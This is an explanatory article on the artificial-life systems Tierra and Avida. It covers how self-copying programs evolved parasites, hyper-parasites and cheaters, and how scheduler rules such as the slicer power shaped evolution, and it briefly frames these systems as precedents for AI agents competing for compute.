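# Self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida, and what they show about AI agents competing for compute

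## How a computer program can copy itself and evolve

Tierra and Avida are computer systems in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for the processor time and memory that copying takes. Researchers call these programs digital organisms. The ecologist Thomas Ray first ran Tierra in January 1990, and a group at the California Institute of Technology built Avida in 1993. Both belong to artificial life, a field that studies evolution and other properties of living things outside organic chemistry. In both systems, the programs evolved strategies that nobody had written, including forms of parasitism. People now run many copies of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) at once, so these older systems are an obvious place to look for precedents.

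### Three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection needs variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring share their parents' differences) and differential propagation (some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves). Where all three hold, features that lead to more copies become more common without anyone choosing them. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, argue that Avida's populations meet all three conditions and are therefore a real case of evolution, not a simulation of one.

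Programs can inherit instructions because of the way computers store them. A program is a list of instructions in memory, each an elementary step such as adding two numbers or copying the contents of one memory cell into another. The processor works through the list, but the list is also data, so a program can contain instructions that copy the program itself. LaBar and colleagues describe four steps in Avida. The program first reserves blank space for its offspring. It then sets two markers, one where it will read and one where it will write, exactly one program length apart. Next it runs a copy instruction repeatedly, and both markers move forward one cell each time. Finally it runs a divide instruction, which splits off the new program and lets it run by itself. The offspring has the parent's exact sequence of instructions (its genotype), including the ones that do the copying.

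Variation comes from errors that the experimenters introduce on purpose. LaBar and colleagues set Avida to change one randomly chosen instruction in about 15 per cent of births. Most of these changes do nothing useful, but a few alter how the program copies itself, and its offspring inherit the change.

Some programs spread faster than others almost automatically, because the speed of copying depends on a program's instructions. As an invented example, suppose one program needs 800 steps of processor time to copy itself and a mutant of it needs 720. If all the programs run at the same speed and every copy keeps copying itself, a program that needs *s* steps has 2^(*t*/*s*) descendants after *t* steps. After 7,200 steps the original has doubled nine times and the mutant ten times, so the mutant has twice as many descendants. After 72,000 steps the gap is ten doublings, so a ten per cent saving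 in steps has given the mutant 1,024 times as many descendants as the original.

### Processor time and memory as resources

Those numbers would soon exceed any computer's memory. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, gives the conditions for Darwinian evolution in programs as self-replication in a finite environment with heritable variation. If memory were unlimited, the slower program in the example would become a smaller share of the population but would keep multiplying. Once memory is full, each new program must take the space of an old one, so the slower type can disappear.

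Each step of copying a program takes processor time, because a program is inert data unless the processor runs it, and each finished copy occupies memory. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, compared processor time to the energy that organisms draw from the sun and memory to the space they live in. Adami, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, similarly compares processor time in Avida to the carbon source for bacteria in a dish, except that nothing can substitute for processor time. People in the AI industry call processor time and memory together "compute".

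Processor time determines how fast a program copies itself, and memory limits how many programs can exist at once. A program can therefore gain an advantage over its rivals by copying itself in fewer steps, getting a larger share of processor time, or staying in memory longer. Which of these helps most depends on how the system divides processor time and which programs it removes when memory runs out.

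### Core War and the first soup of instructions

In May 1984 A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War, a game played between programs, in *Scientific American*. According to his later summary of the rules in his *Computer Recreations* column, two players each write a program in a simple language named Redcode, and the programs go into Core, a circular array of several thousand memory locations. The programs take turns executing instructions. A program loses when it can no longer run, typically because the other has overwritten part of its code. Dewdney said the idea came from a story about a program named Creeper, which is quoted in Coding Horror's *Core War*. In the story, which may not be true, a programmer at a corporate laboratory wrote Creeper to do nothing except duplicate itself, and its copies were soon crowding useful programs and data out of memory.

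Self-copying turned out to be a good strategy in Core War, since a program with many copies is hard to kill. But Core War programs don't evolve, because the rules include no copying errors and new designs come from the players between matches. Ray classed them with computer viruses and worms as programs that can replicate but, fortunately in his view, cannot evolve.

Steen Rasmussen, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, added copying errors. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes a simulator named VENUS, a circular memory in which every address holds one of Redcode's ten instructions. Up to 220 pointers mark where instructions are running. An instruction runs only if the addresses around it hold enough of a computational allowance, which refills a little at each update, so processing is scarce locally as well as overall. The team called worlds with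 a slow refill "deserts" and those with a fast refill "jungles". Whenever an instruction copies a memory cell, the copied word has some chance of turning into a random instruction. New pointers also appear at random places.

Programs written by people, both the team's own designs and programs from Core War contests, were too brittle for the noise there and died out after a number of generations. One self-copying program that the team used to seed their runs had eight instructions, and a change to any of them, or a stray pointer running through its code, was enough to stop it copying. Programs also had no protection from their neighbours. In Adami's account, they inevitably overwrote the programs next to them while trying to copy themselves, so populations died very quickly.

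That account is right about the hand-written programs, but activity in VENUS did not always stop. In one jungle, after about 100,000 updates, two large structures had taken over more than a third of the memory. They consisted mainly of two instructions, one that copies a memory cell and one that starts an additional pointer. The mixture was very hard to disturb because the copying instruction usually copied one of the two, and the pointer-making instruction kept both of them running. Rasmussen and colleagues note, however, that the mixture never made a true copy of itself. It had no boundary or fixed order, and it merged with whatever it met. Only the rough mix of instructions persisted, which left selection little inherited detail to act on. The team reported that the process got stuck after three successive stages.

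### Why ordinary machine code is brittle

Ray visited the artificial life group at Los Alamos in October 1989 with a plan similar to Rasmussen's. Rasmussen wanted self-copying to emerge from a soup of instructions, whereas Ray wanted to start with a program that already copied itself and see what it would turn into. By Ray's account, only Rasmussen believed in the approach. The others (Chris Langton, Doyne Farmer, Walter Fontana and Stephanie Forrest) told him that computer languages are too brittle and that random changes to a program would produce only junk.

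Ray calls a machine language brittle when virtually none of the programs that could be written in it work. If so few work, a random change to one of them will almost never produce another working program. Offspring with errors die, so programs copy themselves without any lasting variation.

Much of the trouble with mutating ordinary machine code comes from the numbers its instructions often contain, as in an instruction to continue at address 1,047. If a mutation changes that number, the processor continues from an unrelated part of the code. Inserting one instruction near the start of the program shifts everything after it by one, so other addresses may also become wrong. Numbers also greatly increase how many different instructions are possible. Redcode has only ten basic instructions, but Ray counted about 10^11 different ones when the numbers attached to them are included. The genetic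 code, by comparison, has 64 codons that specify 20 amino acids.

Ray replied to the sceptics that their argument would also rule out biological evolution. Almost every random change to DNA that has an effect is harmful, a small fraction makes no difference, and a far smaller fraction helps, yet life still evolves. But he accepted that existing machine languages were probably too brittle, because nobody had designed them to survive random changes, so he designed a new one for Tierra. It has 32 instructions, none of which contain numbers, and its programs find places in memory by matching short patterns. If an instruction makes no sense in context, the processor ignores it, records an error and moves on. Mutations still do a lot of damage, but some leave a program that runs.

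Ray wrote software that simulated a computer, and his new machine language ran on this virtual computer. He did this partly to make it easier for programs to evolve. His most urgent reason, he said, was containment. Programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms that keep changing and are therefore hard to eradicate. Programs on a virtual computer are only data to the real machine, and are no more dangerous than a text file. A virtual computer can also be moved to new hardware when the old hardware becomes obsolete.

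One person wrote the rules that Tierra's programs run under, and he designed them so that evolution would work. This affects what lessons can be drawn from Tierra.

### How rare self-copying programs are

Very few programs can copy themselves, even in a language designed for evolution. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) measured how few by testing every possible eight-instruction program in Avida to see whether it could reproduce. Avida's language has 26 instructions, so there are 26^8 such programs, or about 209 billion. The study also tested every seven-instruction program, and earlier work had covered those with five and six.

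| Length in instructions | Possible programs | Programs that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,881,376 | 0 |
| 6 | 308,915,776 | 0 |
| 7 | about 8.03 billion | 0 |
| 8 | about 208.8 billion | 914 |

Of all possible eight-instruction programs, 914 copy themselves, or one in about 228 million. No shorter program does. All 914 contain the three instructions that reserve space, copy and divide. Nearly three billion eight-instruction programs contain all three, but only about one in 3.3 million of those copies itself. The rest have the instructions in an unsuitable order or lack a way of repeating the copy step.

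The 914 self-copying programs are not scattered evenly. Any eight-instruction program has 200 neighbours that differ from it in a single instruction (eight positions with 25 alternatives each). Twenty of the self-copying programs are so brittle that none of their 200 neighbours copies itself. But nearly three quarters of the 914 belong to four large clusters, in which evolution can move from one working program to the next through single changes. When C G and colleagues let each of the 914 evolve in ten separate populations, with programs free to grow longer, almost all of them improved, though some types improved far more than others.

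Programs longer than eight instructions can also reproduce. LaBar and colleagues found 75 that could among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, about one in 13 million. Only 22 of the 75 could make exact copies. The other 53 miscopied themselves in the same way every time, but their offspring could still reproduce and eventually gave rise to accurate copiers.

Given these odds, experimenters usually start a run with a self-copying program that they have written themselves, called the ancestor, but self-copiers can also arise from random programs. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a soup with 131,072 random programs, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and split it again. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They credited this mainly to the programs rewriting themselves and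 one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised this explanation in *BFF*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the first paper. They found that random mutation with a well-chosen mix of instructions produces a self-copier at least as fast, and that interaction between programs is what lets it spread. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a self-copier arise, although one that they wrote by hand quickly and often took over the soup.

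### Fitness with and without a score

None of the random soups contained a score for copying well, whereas most of what engineers call evolutionary computing uses a score to select candidates. To evolve a better timetable, for example, an engineer writes a function that grades timetables. The software grades a batch of candidates, discards the worst, duplicates the best with small changes, and repeats. The grade is an explicit measure of fitness, and the experimenter decides what earns a good one. Ray points out that the candidates contain no mechanism for replication, and the simulator copies them if they survive its selection.

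Programs in Tierra copy themselves, and nobody grades them. Their fitness is implicit, meaning that it is the number of descendants they leave, and any trait that raises that number counts, whether or not anyone anticipated it. Ray thought the absence of a grading function was decisive, because programs that evolve freely would find ways to exploit one another that no designer of such a function would think of.

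He was right about the exploitation, but experimenters still influence which programs succeed under implicit fitness. They decide how the processor divides its time, which programs are removed when memory is full, and whether one program may read another's code. Changing any of these rules can change which program wins. Avida combines the two kinds of fitness, because its programs copy themselves but receive extra processor time for completing computing tasks that the experimenters chose.

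AI agents also run on processor time and memory, which somebody has to supply. If copies of these agents come to compete for compute, whether we can use Tierra and Avida to predict what will spread depends on how many of their results follow from copying, error and scarcity alone, and how many from rules that Ray and Avida's builders happened to write.

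## Tierra: parasites and cheaters in a shared memory

Ray wrote his first self-copying program for Tierra to check that the simulator worked. He first ran it on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), Ray expected to need years to get any evolution out of the system. The first run produced parasites, and he never had to write another program. Later he also found programs that resisted parasites, programs that captured the parasites' processors, and small cheaters that exploited descendants of the programs that captured processors.

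All of these strategies use the machine's own rules. Ray published the ancestor's full code, so a reader can follow most of the steps instruction by instruction.

### The machine and its permission rule

Tierra's soup is a block of memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Each instruction is one of 32 kinds and takes up five bits, so the soup has 300,000 bits. Every program has its own virtual processor, with four registers (slots that each hold one number), a stack for setting a few numbers aside, and an instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next. After running an instruction, the processor moves the pointer along by one, unless the instruction was a jump.

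Tierra's jumps use patterns, which Ray called templates, instead of numbered addresses. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when they run, and a row of them spells out a pattern of 0s and 1s. If 0001 follows a jump, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110 (the same pattern with the 0s and 1s swapped), and the program continues from there. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which find each other by complementary surfaces rather than by address. If the search finds no match within its range, generally 200 to 400 instructions, the processor ignores the jump and records an error. The search does not stop at the edge of the program that started it.

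Tierra protects memory only against writing. When a program asks for memory, the system gives it the sole right to write there. A program can hold two blocks at a time, one for itself and one for an unfinished offspring. Ray wanted an equivalent of the cell membrane because programs in Core War and similar systems destroyed each other on contact. He called the membrane "semi-permeable" because any program can still read another's code and run it in place on its own processor.

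The slicer keeps the programs in a circular queue and gives each a short turn on the real processor. A newborn program enters the queue just ahead of its parent, so it waits a full round for its first turn. Ray could make the length of a turn depend on the length of the program, and this choice changes what evolves. In the runs whose ecology he studied closely, he used a setting that favoured short programs.

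The reaper starts removing programs when the soup is 80 per cent full. It also has a queue, which newborn programs join at the bottom, and it always removes the program at the top. A program that causes an error moves up one place, unless the program above it has made more errors. A program can move down a place by successfully running either of two instructions that are hard to run without an error. Faulty programs therefore die early, and the others become more likely to be removed as they age. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but does not erase the code, which stays in the soup until another program writes over it.

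Ray set two mutation rates. At the background rate, the system flipped one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions it executed. At the copying rate, it flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, so an 80-instruction program made one faulty copy in every 12 to 31. Instructions also misfired occasionally. For example, the instruction that adds 1 to a register sometimes added 0 or 2.

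### How the ancestor copies itself

The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are the 0s and 1s of its twelve templates. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives a commented listing, numbered 0 to 79, which falls into five parts.

| Instructions | Part | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Start template, 1111 | Marks where the program begins |
| 4–22 | Self-measurement | Finds the start and the end and works out the length |
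| 23–39 | Reproduction loop | Requests memory, calls the copy procedure, splits off the offspring, starts again |
| 40–74 | Copy procedure, which begins with the template 1100 | Copies the program one instruction at a time |
| 75–79 | End template, 1110, and one spacer | Marks where the program ends |

The program first measures its own length. It searches backward for its start template and stores the address, then searches forward for the template 1110 and subtracts one address from the other. To allow for the length of a template, it also needs the number 4, which it makes by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and doubling that twice. The measured length is 80.

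Next the program requests 80 cells of memory and calls the copy procedure. The procedure copies one instruction, lowers a counter by one, and stops if the counter has reached zero. Otherwise it advances the read and write addresses by one and repeats. Each round takes ten steps (instructions executed), so copying accounts for about 800 of the 839 steps in the ancestor's first replication. When the copy is complete, the divide instruction gives the offspring its own processor and ends the parent's write access to that block.

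The parent then requests another block. It does not measure itself again, because the copy procedure stores its start address and length on the stack when it begins and restores them to the registers when it ends. Skipping the measurement saves 26 steps, so every later replication takes 813.

A single ancestor and its descendants take about 400,000 steps to fill the soup to the reaper's threshold, when it holds around 375 programs. After that, most programs reproduce only once before the reaper removes them.

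### A parasite from one flipped bit

Ray followed the first run on a bar chart of how many programs there were of each length. Levy describes how programs of 79 instructions appeared and overtook those of 80, followed by slightly shorter ones. Then the bar for programs of 45 instructions began to grow. Ray believed that a program needed at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself. That estimate was too high, since later runs produced self-copying programs of 22 instructions, but the 45-instruction program could not in fact copy itself alone.

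Ray named genotypes by their length and the order in which they appeared, so the first one of length 45 is 0045aaa. It can arise from a mutation in instruction 42 of the ancestor, the third symbol of the template 1100 at the head of the copy procedure. Flipping the lowest bit of that instruction changes the template to 1110, which is also the ancestor's end template. When the mutant measures itself, its forward search stops at the altered template. It therefore calculates its length as 45, requests 45 cells, and copies only instructions 0 to 44. The offspring, 0045aaa, can measure itself, request memory and divide, but it has lost nearly all of the copy procedure.

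When 0045aaa is due to copy itself, it searches for the template 1100, which its own code lacks, so the search continues into the surrounding memory. If an ancestor is within range, the search finds the ancestor's copy procedure, and the parasite's instruction pointer moves there. The parasite's processor then runs the ancestor's instructions with the parasite's address and length in its registers, so it copies the parasite. The procedure then returns the pointer to the parasite, which splits off its offspring as usual. Judging by the published listing, even the original mutant must have borrowed a neighbour's procedure, because the flip that shortened its measurement also removed the template its own call needed.

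So the parasite didn't have to evolve a way of finding other programs. When the ancestor calls its copy procedure, it searches nearby memory and finds its own only because that one is closest. A program that loses the procedure finds a neighbour's instead.

The mutation is not very rare either. At Ray's copying error rates, any particular bit of the ancestor should change about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births. A birth takes just over 800 steps, so copying errors alone would produce this exact mutant every 4 to 10 million steps in a soup of ancestors, and background mutation would make it more frequent. This estimate fits Ray's report that parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, which took his laptop well under an hour.

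The parasite 0045aaa doesn't stop its host from reproducing, because the host keeps its own processor and two processors can run the same instructions without interfering with each other. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that these were "parasites that cause their hosts no harm", and in his 1991 paper he also used the biologists' term commensal, for an organism that lives off another without hurting it. The parasites do harm hosts indirectly, by competing with them for memory. A parasite copies 45 instructions where its host copies 80, so it reproduces in little more than half the steps, and every new parasite takes up memory that a host could have had. The parasites that later evolved in Avida took processor time directly from their hosts.

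### Resistance, and a way round it

Some programs of 79 instructions could resist parasites. Ray put a single parasite, 0045aaa, between two copies of the genotype 0079aab in a soup. The parasite reproduced for a while and then died out. When he used ancestors instead of 0079aab, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. In soups he left to evolve, programs of length 79 sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing.

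A text in the archive of Ars Electronica, a festival of digital art, explains how hosts became immune, though it does not mention 0079aab. The ancestor's copy procedure restores the start address and length when it finishes. Immune hosts do not keep this information, so a parasite that runs an immune host's procedure loses its own location and length and cannot copy itself again. The host also loses its own location and length, so it has to measure itself before every replication.

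Levy says that this re-measurement took a lot of processor time and made the host longer. Going by the published figures, it could take little time, since the ancestor measures itself in 26 steps, about 3 per cent of a replication. 0079aab is also one instruction shorter than the ancestor, so whatever made it resistant did not add to its length.

Parasites of length 51 occasionally invaded soups full of 79s. Ray tested one of them, 0051aao, against 0079aab, and the two settled into a stable cycle. He also tested the fourteen other 51-instruction genotypes he had found before it, and none could invade. 0051aao descends directly from 0045aaa, with seven instructions in place of instruction 39. Ray did not know where the seven instructions had come from, and concluded only that 0051aao had evolved "some way to circumvent" the resistance. The Ars Electronica text describes one method that would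 work against forgetful hosts: the parasite measures itself again before each replication too.

Ray also noticed that parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code from one program to another, which may explain the insertion. They probably did this because they could not distinguish the code of living programs from that of dead or unfinished ones. Once a soup contained such parasites, evolution continued even with all the built-in mutation switched off.

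### How a hyper-parasite captures a processor

Running another program's code carries a risk, because the code may do something other than what the caller needs. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, lists the information in code and processor time as two resources that digital organisms came to exploit in one another. The parasite 0045aaa exploits the information in another program's code by running that code on its own processor. The companion page *hyper-parasites* describes this as a vulnerability that a new class of programs came to exploit.

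The hyper-parasite 0080gai is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. Its copy procedure jumps into 0080gai's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the program that called it, so a parasite's instruction pointer that enters the procedure never gets back to the parasite. Unlike the ancestor, 0080gai also measures itself again after each reproduction. When the parasite's processor runs that code, it replaces the parasite's address and length in its registers with those of 0080gai, and from then on it makes copies of 0080gai.

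None of this breaks the memory protection, because the hyper-parasite never writes in the parasite's block. The parasite's own processor changes the contents of its registers by running the hyper-parasite's instructions, which it is allowed to do. The rule protects programs from being overwritten, but it doesn't protect a processor that is running another program's code.

A hyper-parasite harms its victim far more than a parasite harms its host. It takes the parasite's processor, so the parasite can no longer reproduce and the hyper-parasite can produce two offspring at once. When no parasites are around, it copies itself normally. Ray reports that hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and took over the soup.

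### Programs that need neighbours of their own kind

With the parasites gone, most programs in the soup were close relatives with very similar code. Ray then found shorter hyper-parasites, 61 instructions long, that could reproduce only next to programs like themselves, and he called them social.

For example, after the genotype 0061acg replicates, it has to return to its own beginning to measure itself again, but the template it jumps to is at the end of its code. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands on the template at that neighbour's end, and the instruction pointer then runs off the end of the neighbour into the beginning of 0061acg. Without such a neighbour, the replication fails.

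The arrangement seems to benefit the programs because it makes them shorter. The social programs are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates are three symbols long instead of four. Three symbols allow only eight different templates, but the programs can manage with so few because they catch each other's jumps, which lets one template serve two purposes.

Ray connected this with the evolution of cooperation in biology, where close relatedness helps cooperation to spread. In Tierra, even an unrelated neighbour will do if it has the right template at its end, and having the template does the neighbour no harm. In a soup of near-identical programs almost every neighbour has it, so a program that depends on its neighbours will rarely lack one it can use.

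But the method only works if nothing else sits between the two programs. 0027aab, a cheater of only 27 instructions, reproduces when it lies between them. The pointer runs off the end of the social program above and enters the cheater. The cheater puts its own address and length into the registers, then passes the pointer to the social program below, just past the code where that program measures itself. The social program's processor then copies the cheater. Ray classed these cheaters as hyper-hyper-parasites.

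Levy writes that the rivalry between hosts and parasites developed within ten minutes on Ray's laptop, but Ray puts the whole arms race at about a billion steps. The laptop would have needed more than three days to run that many, so Levy's figure can cover only the opening stages. Those stages were also the most repeatable. Levy reports that parasites and an arms race emerged in run after run, but the Ars Electronica text says only that hosts "sometimes" went beyond immunity to hyper-parasitism. Ray (1995) found that parasites tended to die out once selection had made the programs very compact, and that they persisted longer when mutation was slower.

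### Why host and parasite numbers cycle

To study population changes separately from evolution, Ray set the mutation rates to zero. He also had to require that every offspring be an exact copy, because the parasites would otherwise have kept scrambling code. Under these conditions, the populations of 0045aaa and the ancestor rose and fell in turn.

When parasites are rare and hosts are common, nearly every parasite has a host's copy procedure within range, and parasites multiply faster than hosts because they are shorter. The soup is already full, so the reaper makes room for new programs by killing those at the top of its queue, and the number of hosts falls. More and more parasites then find no host within a few hundred instructions. Each failed call to the copy procedure counts as an error, which moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. The parasites die off, which frees memory, and the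 hosts recover.

Ray compared this to the predator and prey equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published in the 1920s. With *H* for the number of hosts and *P* for the number of parasites, they are:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *bHP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cHP* − *dP*

Without parasites, hosts grow at rate *a*, and each parasite reduces that rate by *b*. Parasites die at rate *d*, and each host raises their reproduction rate by *c*. The parasite population *P* grows when the host population *H* is above *d*/*c*, and *H* grows when *P* is below *a*/*b*. The two populations reach their highs and lows at different times, so neither settles at a constant size.

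The equations match Tierra only loosely. The term *bHP* usually stands for predators eating prey, whereas Tierra's parasites hold hosts back only by crowding them. The equations also set no upper limit on the number of hosts, but Tierra's memory does. They do share one feature with Tierra, which is that parasites can't reproduce without hosts nearby. The dissertation *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* added a hand-designed predator to Tierra and found a similar cycle. The predator could survive and reproduce only with the processor time it gained from its prey.

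Two of Ray's settings contribute to the cycle. The first limits how far a call can search, which makes a scarcity of hosts dangerous to parasites. Without this limit, a few surviving hosts could serve every parasite in the soup, because running a copy procedure does not use it up. The second makes the reaper penalise failed calls, so a parasite without a host dies sooner than it would from age alone.

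These cycles occurred in runs without mutation, so only the numbers of hosts and parasites changed. Ray's page *immunity* describes a different alternation, in which the programs themselves change through mutation as hosts evolve a defence, parasites overcome it, and hosts evolve another.

### Parasites and the number of size classes

Tierra produced great variety from its one ancestor. Ray measured this variety mainly by size class, meaning all the programs of one length. In one run of 526 million steps, 366 size classes appeared, though only 93 of them ever reached five individuals. Over several days, an automatic recorder collected more than 29,000 self-copying genotypes of over 300 lengths. Far fewer persisted together at any one time, and a soup typically came to hold about a dozen lasting size classes within the first 100 million steps.

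Ray wanted to know how so many self-copying programs could coexist, so he first ran pairs of them against each other without parasites or mutation. A genotype of length 79 entered a small, stable cycle with one of length 80, and also with one of length 81. Against length 82, the cycle held for about 4 million steps and then became chaotic, with neither side ahead. The 79s had a clear advantage over length 90 and eliminated length 93 in about 6 million steps. Length 89 was an exception, disappearing in under a million steps because it needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself.

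These trials show that selection acted slowly on small differences in program length. They also show that a cycle alone is not evidence of parasitism, since two ordinary hosts could produce one.

Ray then started a soup with 20 size classes of hosts. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he ran the same community again with the parasite 0045aaa added, 15 host size classes survived for 30 million steps, along with the parasite.

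But Ray reports only one run with the parasite and one without it, so we can't tell how much the number of survivors varies by chance. He suggested that the parasite acted as a keystone species, one that keeps many others in the community. In the textbook case, a predator eats so many of the strongest competitors that weaker ones can survive.

It isn't obvious how that would work in Tierra. A parasite doesn't damage the particular host whose code it uses, and the reaper kills programs according to their place in the queue. Crowding should therefore affect all the hosts, and Ray did not show why it would affect the short, dominant ones more. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria took up the question again in Avida in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*.

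### What depended on open code

Nearly the whole arms race depended on the rule that any processor may run any program's code. If Ray had limited each processor to its own program's memory, the mutant with the flipped bit could not have called a neighbour's copy procedure, and 0045aaa would never have appeared. Immunity would then have been no advantage, and no foreign processor would have ended up running a hyper-parasite's code. The jump that 0061acg uses to return to its beginning would have failed, so cheaters would have had nothing to exploit.

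That argument rests on reading the code. Ray's papers report no run in which programs were barred from executing each other's code, and other forms of exploitation might have evolved under such a rule. If programs could still read each other's memory, one might have evolved to copy a neighbour's instructions into its own offspring. The effect would also depend on whether the rule covered dead programs. The reaper leaves their code in the soup, so a rule that protected only living programs would still let a parasite run a dead program's copy procedure.

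Pachepsky, Taylor and Jones make a related complaint in *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability in a Simple Artificial Ecosystem*. They credit parasitism with most of Tierra's interesting results, but find it hard to generalize from them because the system is complicated and control experiments are difficult to set up. They built a much simpler model and compared runs in which organisms could form partnerships by feeding on each other's waste with runs in which they could not. Many lasting types arose only in the runs that allowed partnerships. Ray's work includes no comparable test of Tierra's permission rule.

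Some of what evolved in Tierra did not depend on programs using each other's code. Shorter programs spread because they copied themselves in fewer steps. In one run, programs lost their end template and evolved a new, unplanned way to measure themselves. They found the distance from their beginning to a template in the middle of their code, then doubled it.

Programs in Tierra could also use each other's code to mutual benefit. Ray split the ancestor by hand into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions. Each could measure itself, but only the longer one had the copy procedure. Neither could reproduce alone, but both reproduced when run together, and the partnership was stable. Ray did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved without his help.

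Ray wrote that the interactions between his programs "are not programmed into the system", but also that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which interactions are possible, and he gave parasitism as an example. The two statements are compatible because he wrote no parasites himself, only a system that automatically sends a program that loses its copy procedure to its neighbour's. He could not say which features of that system were essential, because his first instruction set and first program had worked straight away, leaving him nothing to compare them with.

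The same permission rule limited how programs could hurt each other. Because they could not write to each other's memory, a parasite could not destroy its host and could only crowd it out by reproducing faster. It reproduced faster because it was short, and how much a short program gained from that depended on the slicer.

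## Tierra: how the rule for sharing processor time steered evolution

Copying quickly is an advantage only if the slicer gives short and long programs similar amounts of processor time. Ray could control this with one number in the slicer's rule. When he set it low, programs shrank to about a quarter of the ancestor's length. When he set it high, programs in one run grew to nearly three hundred times the ancestor's length.

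### The slicer power

Ray made the number of steps in a program's turn proportional to the program's length raised to a power, which he called the slicer power. With *L* for the length, *p* for the power and *c* for a constant that is the same for every program:

steps per turn = *c* × *L*^*p*

At a power of 0, every program gets the same number of steps per turn. At a power of 1, a program twice as long gets twice as many steps. Ray called this setting size-neutral because every instruction in the soup then has the same chance of running, regardless of the length of its program. Powers below 1 favour short programs, and powers above 1 favour long ones.

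The neutral point is at 1 because the cost of copying also grows with length. The ancestor's 813 steps per repeat copy are 10 for each of its 80 instructions plus 13 for everything else. If we ignore the 13 and write *k* for the number of steps per instruction copied, a copy costs *kL* steps. Dividing the steps in a turn by the steps in a copy gives the number of copies per turn:

copies per turn = *cL*^*p* / *kL* = (*c*/*k*) × *L*^(*p* − 1)

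When *p* is 1, the length drops out, and a program can copy itself faster than its rivals only by lowering *k*.

For example, the parasite 0045aaa would need about 45 × 10 + 13 = 463 steps per copy at the ancestor's rate. The table compares the parasite with the ancestor, assuming that the parasite always finds a host's copy procedure and that neither program makes errors.

| Slicer power | Parasite's turn as a fraction of the ancestor's | Parasite births per ancestor birth |
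|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

With equal turns, the parasite has about 1.8 offspring for every one of the ancestor's. With turns proportional to length, it falls slightly behind because it spreads its 13 extra steps over fewer instructions. With turns proportional to the square of length, it has about half as many offspring as its host. The parasite's code and its method of borrowing a copy procedure are the same in every row of the table.

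These figures cover births only. Deaths depend on the reaper, which selects programs by age and errors, not length. A parasite that often fails to find a host would therefore do worse at every setting than the table implies.

### What evolved under each setting

When Ray favoured short programs, as he did in the runs where hosts and parasites cycled, small parasites proliferated.

When he favoured long programs, their lengths usually increased gradually and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. The programs did not grow simply by joining copies of themselves end to end. In one run they kept growing, to more than 23,000 instructions. If that run used the usual soup of 60,000 instructions, a single program of this length and its unfinished offspring would have filled more than three quarters of it, leaving almost no room for competitors.

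Ray made his longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion steps, at the size-neutral setting. The minicomputers and mainframes he used for long runs executed about a million steps a minute, so the longest run would have taken about two days. He also let programs search for templates up to 10,000 instructions away, so that long programs could evolve if length gave them an advantage.

Program lengths hardly changed for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, depending on the run, and programs with 80-odd instructions dominated. Then, within 1 or 2 million steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. None of these communities went back to short programs.

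The change was surprisingly fast. A soup of 375 ancestors needs about 300,000 steps for every program to reproduce once, so the takeover lasted fewer than ten generations. Longer programs do have a small advantage at this setting, because the fixed number of steps that reproduction requires regardless of length is spread over more instructions. But for a program of 400 instructions the advantage is little more than 1 per cent, which could not have spread so fast. Something else must have produced the jump, perhaps a mistake in self-measurement that made offspring several times too long, but Ray's first papers do not identify the cause.

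The communities of long programs were less steady. One or two lengths would dominate for a long time, and then a period would follow in which no length did. In the most chaotic of these periods, many programs could reproduce, but their offspring were never even the same length as the parent. Eventually one or a few lengths took over again. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts.

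### Communities that died out

Two communities died after long runs. In one, a chaotic period left only a few programs that could still reproduce, and their offspring were sterile. When those few died, probably from accumulated mutations, nothing in the soup could copy itself.

Ray thought both communities died because the average program had grown tenfold during these runs and he had not lowered the mutation rate to compensate. They died soon after the dominant length rose from around 400 to between 700 and 1,400. He thought the genotypes "may simply have 'melted'" because hardly any program of that length could still produce accurate copies.

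Ray's usual settings make this explanation plausible. Copying errors spoiled at most about one in twelve of the ancestor's copies, but a program of 1,000 instructions averages 0.4 to 1 errors per copy, and background mutations add to these. Biologists use the term "error threshold" for the mutation rate above which selection can no longer preserve a genotype. A third community died abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate to a high level, which also fits his explanation.

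When the rule favours short programs, they outcompete long ones before copying errors become a serious danger to the long ones. The size-neutral slicer removed that pressure, so programs grew until their length made accurate copying unlikely.

### A program of 22 instructions

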